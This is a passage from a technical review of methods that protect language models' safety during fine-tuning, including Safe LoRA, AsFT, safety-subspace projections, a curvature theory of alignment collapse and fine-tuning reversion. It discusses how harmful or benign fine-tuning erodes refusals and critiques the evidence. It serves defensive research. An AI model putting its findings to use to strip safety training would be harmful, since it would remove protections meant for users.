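For speed, the method normally uses C = VVᵀ/‖V‖ instead. With this version, Llama 2 trained on 100 harmful examples had an average harm rating of 1.055 on the scale from 1 to 5. Hsu and colleagues report that safety stayed similar to the original model's after training on only harmful data.

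The formulas raise doubts about why the method works. If V is square and invertible, the exact C is the identity matrix, and the projection changes nothing. V is probably both in Llama 2 7B, because the attention matrices that Safe LoRA edits there are square, and training all the weights of a model usually changes them at least slightly in every output direction.

Safe LoRA's fast version rescales the update rather than projecting it. It multiplies the part of the update along each of V's main output directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ measures how much chat training changed that direction. If V had only two such directions, with σ of 0.3 and 0.1, then ‖V‖ would be about 0.32, and the method would keep 28% of the update along the first direction and 3% along the second. An exact projection would keep all of both. Safe LoRA may therefore protect refusals partly by shrinking the update. Shrinking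 the update in the same layers by the same amount, without using V, would show how much V's directions contribute.

### AsFT

AsFT uses the same difference between chat and base weights, which it calls the alignment direction, but applies its constraint during training:

total loss = task loss + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

I is the identity matrix, so the penalty falls on the part of the update perpendicular to the alignment direction.

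Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe the safe region of a model's weights as a narrow basin that runs along the alignment direction. The idea comes from moving the weights and checking when safety fails. Llama 2 stayed safe under a change 13 times as large along the alignment direction as along a direction learned from harmful data. The ratio was 44 for Qwen2 and 67 for Gemma 2.

They tested AsFT on 1,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful. The table gives the share of harmful answers, with task accuracy in parentheses:

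| Experiments averaged | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, four tasks | 35.5% (63.1%) | 14.5% (62.2%) | 6.9% (65.6%) |
| Four models, news classification | 43.1% (88.3%) | 12.2% (84.8%) | 7.6% (87.8%) |

These are good results, though neither measure would detect the false refusals that some weight repairs caused in Chhabra and colleagues' comparison. The results also provide little evidence about benign data. After training on news articles with no harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers only 2.4% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6% with AsFT.

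It is less clear whether they show that safety can be separated from task learning. A weight matrix has millions of entries, so almost every possible update is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. If C projects onto a single direction, the penalty covers almost the whole update and works much like an ordinary penalty on distance from the original weights. If C is instead the exact matrix projection from Safe LoRA and V is invertible, the penalty is zero. In another test, penalizing only the part of the update along the alignment direction did not reduce harm at any strength, as we'd expect if that part is tiny. A more useful control would penalize the whole update.

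As further evidence, harmful updates were closer to perpendicular to the alignment direction than random ones, with average cosines of 0.0006 and 0.0085 respectively. But the random figure is suspiciously high. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.0002 for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so harmful updates are not unusually perpendicular by that standard.

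A variant of AsFT gives better evidence for separation. It estimates a harmful direction from harmful data and steers training toward updates perpendicular to it. Averaged over five training set sizes, harmful answers fell from 14.8% to 9.0%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The main method reduced harmful answers further, to an average of 3.2%, but the variant's constraint specifically targeted the estimated harmful direction.

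### Projections onto and away from safety subspaces

Ponkshe and colleagues used base and chat versions of five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each model, they built two candidate safety subspaces. One comes from the difference between the chat and base weights, as in Safe LoRA. For the other, they trained the base model only on answers labeled safe and subtracted the original base weights from the result, which should capture safety more directly.

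In both cases, they used singular value decomposition to rank the output directions by how much of the weight change each accounts for. They kept the top k and built the projection P onto them. They then fine-tuned the safer models on math problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful answers, and edited the finished update in one of two ways:

- projection onto the subspace, which keeps PΔW
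- projection away from it, which keeps ΔW − PΔW

The controls were k directions chosen at random from the same decomposition and the top k directions of a random matrix. Accuracy on GSM8K measured usefulness, and a judge model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

The candidate subspaces contained the same share of the squared length of math updates and harmful updates, and no more than random subspaces did. Yet keeping the top directions raised accuracy more after math training, and harmfulness more after harmful training, than keeping random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions strongly affect behavior in general, not just safety. This counts against Safe LoRA's premise that the part of an update along the alignment directions is the safe part.

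Projecting mixed updates away from the subspace reduced usefulness and harmfulness together. Removing the alignment directions reduced harm about as much as removing random directions did, but it lowered math accuracy more.

The detailed scores are less uniform than this suggests. The table shows what remained of the effects of mixed training when only the top quarter of the alignment directions was kept, calculated from the reported scores:

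| Model | Math gain kept | Added harmfulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 39% |

The paper's text presents these scores as the result of removing directions, but the table's caption and the rise in scores fit projection onto them. In the smallest model, the top directions carried mostly useful learning, and in the largest they carried more of the harm. This supports the view that alignment directions have no fixed relation to safety, but it doesn't show that usefulness and harm always change at the same rate.

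The scores are also noisy. Keeping 99% of the directions should change almost nothing, but it lowered the 7B model's harmfulness score from 1.96 to 1.67 (the original model scored 1.30). Random directions lowered it by nearly the same amount. Chance or a side effect of the procedure can evidently move the score by about 0.3, which is more than most of the differences between subspaces.

### Overlap between subspaces

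The team also compared the main directions of different updates, using the overlap

‖AᵀB‖² / (number of directions in the smaller subspace)

A and B each hold perpendicular unit vectors that span one of the two subspaces. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. The team reasons that if a distinct safety subspace existed, updates from safety training and harmful fine-tuning should overlap most, since they change safety in opposite ways. But the largest overlap was between math and harmful updates in the chat models, and between math and safety updates in the models trained only on safe answers.

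Yang, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that harmful updates had almost no component along the alignment direction. They concluded that the directions perpendicular to it are the dangerous ones, while Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that no safety subspace exists. Both results fit the more modest reading that harmful fine-tuning doesn't remove safety by reversing the weight changes that created it.

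To test activations, the team ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of math problems and two of harmful or toxic text. They recorded activations at the last generated token in every layer, found the main directions for each dataset, and measured how much these overlapped between datasets. All pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would, and the two harmful datasets did not always overlap most with each other. The same held after fine-tuning on math or on the mixture.

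This test compares the directions in which activations spread, so it can miss a difference in where they are centered. It therefore does not show that safety is linearly inseparable in activations. Suppose harmful prompts have activations scattered around (4, 1) and harmless ones around (0, 1), with a spread of 0.5 in both coordinates. Both sets span the whole plane, so their overlap is 1, but a line halfway between them separates nearly all the points. The difference in means gives the refusal direction. The last generated token is also a poor place to detect a decision the model makes at the start of its answer.

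### What the negative results rule out

The weight experiments are good evidence against one kind of defense, which treats the main directions of a chat model's weight difference as safety and uses them to filter a finished update. The experiments cover five models and include random controls, and a different method of safety training gave similar results.

They are weaker evidence against constraints during training. A filter removes part of an update that the model already depends on, while a model constrained from the start can learn the task in another way.

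The smallest subspace tested contained 1% of the possible directions, which is about 35 in Qwen2.5 7B. Refusal may depend on only a few directions, and a method that ranks directions by the size of their weight change could easily miss them. ProCon, which takes its direction from activations instead, protected Llama 2's safety without reducing its gain in reasoning. This result shows that anchoring a direction doesn't always impair task learning, even if safety and task learning are entangled, but it doesn't prove that safety can be separated from every task.

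An anchor applied only on harmful prompts, such as the last-layer anchor of Lu and colleagues, doesn't depend on safety and the task using different directions. It leaves activations on the task's own text free to change, within the limits set by the shared weights.

### Why curvature may defeat a fixed constraint

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that a task can start out perpendicular to safety and still damage it later. Their argument concerns weights. It begins by assuming that the original model already gives ideal answers on safety prompts, so that any small weight change Δθ costs

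safety loss ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to each weight direction. The theorem needs three further conditions:

1. Only a few weight directions affect safety strongly. Call the subspace they span M.
2. The first gradient of the task loss, g, is almost perpendicular to M.
3. As the weights move, the gradient turns toward M. The strength of this effect is γ, the length of the part of Hg in M, weighted by F. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, so Hg describes how the gradient changes along the path.

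If training follows the gradient smoothly for a short time t, the weights move by

−tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

The first term hardly enters M but the second does, so the weighted distance into M grows at least as fast as about ½γt². Safety loss is half the square of that distance, or at least about γ²t⁴/8. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16.

For example, take a model with one task weight x and one safety weight y, both starting at 0. Let the task loss be −x − xy. At the start, changing y doesn't affect the task loss, so training moves only x. Once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the task loss, so training moves y too. Early in training, x ≈ t and y ≈ t²/2, where t is training time. If the safety loss is ½y², it is about 0.0002 at t = 0.2 and 0.0032 at t = 0.4.

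The mechanism is plausible, but the proof of the t⁴ law has a gap. The approximation of safety loss leaves an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. At t = 0.1, with equal constants, the error would be ten times the damage the law predicts. The proof would need a tighter bound on that error.

The theorem also describes unconstrained training. A method that removes the part of every update that lies in M keeps the weights from moving into M, so this drift can't occur. The method could still fail if the sensitive directions rotate during training, as Springer and colleagues argue they do. Their appendix shows that the predicted drift persists if the directions rotate slowly enough, but it doesn't prove that a fixed projection fails.

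### How well the curvature theory fits real fine-tuning

The original models in many of these studies already answer some harmful requests, so the theorem's assumption of an ideal original model is clearly false, though an appendix replaces it with a weaker one. Real training also uses noisy batches and optimizers that rescale the gradient, and it runs well beyond the short period the theorem covers. In Asif and Amiri's measurements, attack success had risen by 4 points at step 100 and by 16 at step 400. A t⁴ law would multiply the damage by 256 over that interval. Attack success is not the same as the theorem's safety loss, but the data show no sign of growth that fast.

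Springer and colleagues tested parts of their theory on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. The sample size partly guarantees this result, because 100 gradients can span at most 100 directions. They also calculated ΔθᵀFΔθ for models trained on seven datasets. This score mostly distinguished benign from harmful data with full fine-tuning, but it did not with LoRA, the method used in most anchoring experiments. The score also grows with the size of an update, so a high score may only mean that training changed the weights a lot.

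They say that every kind of fine-tuning they tried made the models more harmful, but their results include exceptions. Llama's harm rating was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either math or dialogue summaries. By contrast, Qwen's rose from 1.24 to 3.63 after LoRA training on 100 math problems. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, also dispute that fine-tuning inevitably makes models less safe. They reduced unsafe answers from a starting rate of 16% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

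Nobody has measured γ, the quantity the theorem depends on. Springer and colleagues call the necessary calculation too expensive, but it doesn't require the whole matrix H. Two gradients are enough:

Hg ≈ (gradient after a small step δg − gradient before it) / δ

Averaging the squared dot products of Hg with each safety example's gradient gives an estimate of γ². With 100 safety examples, this would take about as much compute as a short training run.

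Other measurements suggest that curvature matters, though not exactly as the theorem assumes. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made their model less sensitive to weight changes on safety prompts. Benign fine-tuning then concentrated the sensitivity in late feed-forward layers, which supports the idea that the sensitive directions move. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* studied how further training on general text reversed the fine-tuning of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Curvature contributed more to the reversal when the fine-tuning data contained less general text.

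Directions in activation space can also turn. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) computed a direction that separates reasoning from memorization before and after reinforcement learning, and the two versions had an average cosine of only 0.45. The old direction may still work, though, as it did for refusal in the medical Llama 2. An activation anchor such as ProCon also responds to any weight change that moves the refusal coordinate, including changes caused by curvature, at least on the texts it covers.

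### A persistent pull toward earlier training

Poppi and Lukas (2026) offer a different explanation in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*. They suggest that the long early phase of training shapes a model's behavior deeply, while safety training changes it only slightly, so later fine-tuning on harmless data tends to undo that change.

They define a reversion direction from the model's training history, pointing from its current state toward a "witness" that stands in for its earlier state. For a chat model, the base model from before safety training would be a natural witness. They then measure the cosine between this direction and the drift in activations during fine-tuning. In their main experiments, the cosine was 0.43 after a single update and 0.65 by step 20. Squaring these values gives the reversion direction's share of the squared drift, which rose from 18%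 to 42%. A constraint based only on the first update would therefore underestimate the drift toward the earlier state.

The baseline was a set of random activation directions with no preferred orientation. All 24 measurements, taken across several runs and steps, exceeded its 99th percentile. This test is easy to pass because the 99th percentile in 4,096 dimensions would be a cosine of only about 0.04. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so two unrelated changes can have a much higher cosine. Drift directions from unrelated fine-tuning runs would make a better baseline.

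Blocking movement along the reversion direction is a more informative test. After 100 steps, it changed the cosine from 0.65 to −0.21 and reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss on the task. This is evidence that safety and task learning can be separated in activations, since a direction that carried much of the drift mattered for safety and hardly at all for the task. However, holding the model still along the direction would give a cosine of 0, so the intervention seems to have pushed it the other way, which may explain some of the improvement.

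Poppi and Lukas do not claim that their safety direction is the only one, or that they have observed the earlier state directly. An experiment on image models in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning* (2026) supports the general idea that training history matters. Networks with different early training later learned from identical data, and each drifted more along directions set by its own history.

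The two theories imply different remedies. If the sensitive directions rotate, an anchor has to follow them. If the pull keeps the same direction, a fixed anchor can work, but it must cover that direction and may have to stay active. ProCon's early penalty fits neither theory perfectly, because much of its protection remained after the penalty ended.

### A test that would decide between them

Comparing angles or overlaps can't settle whether safety and task learning are separable, because directions that overlap may still have different effects on behavior. A direct test would hold chosen directions in place during training and measure what happens to both safety and the task:

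1. Choose fine-tuning data that weakens refusals and clearly improves performance on a task.
2. Find k safety directions in the original model, using prompts that will not appear in the safety test.
3. Train with movement along those directions blocked, for several values of k.
4. Repeat with unrelated directions that carry the same share of the drift.
5. For each run, calculate the share of the safety loss prevented and the share of the task gain lost.

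Step 4 matters because a random direction usually carries almost none of the drift, so blocking one shows little. If blocking a small number k of safety directions prevented nearly all the safety loss, kept nearly all the task gain and clearly beat the control, safety would be separable from that task. If blocking them did no better than the control at any k, the two would be entangled, at least as measured with these directions.

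Running the test on both weights and activations would show whether the results conflict because of the kind of direction used or because of differences in models and data. Recomputing the sensitive directions halfway through training would test the curvature theory. If those directions change during training, updated constraints should protect safety better than fixed ones, and the advantage should grow as training continues. Whether safety and task learning can be separated may also depend on the task, especially if it requires the model to stop refusing some requests.
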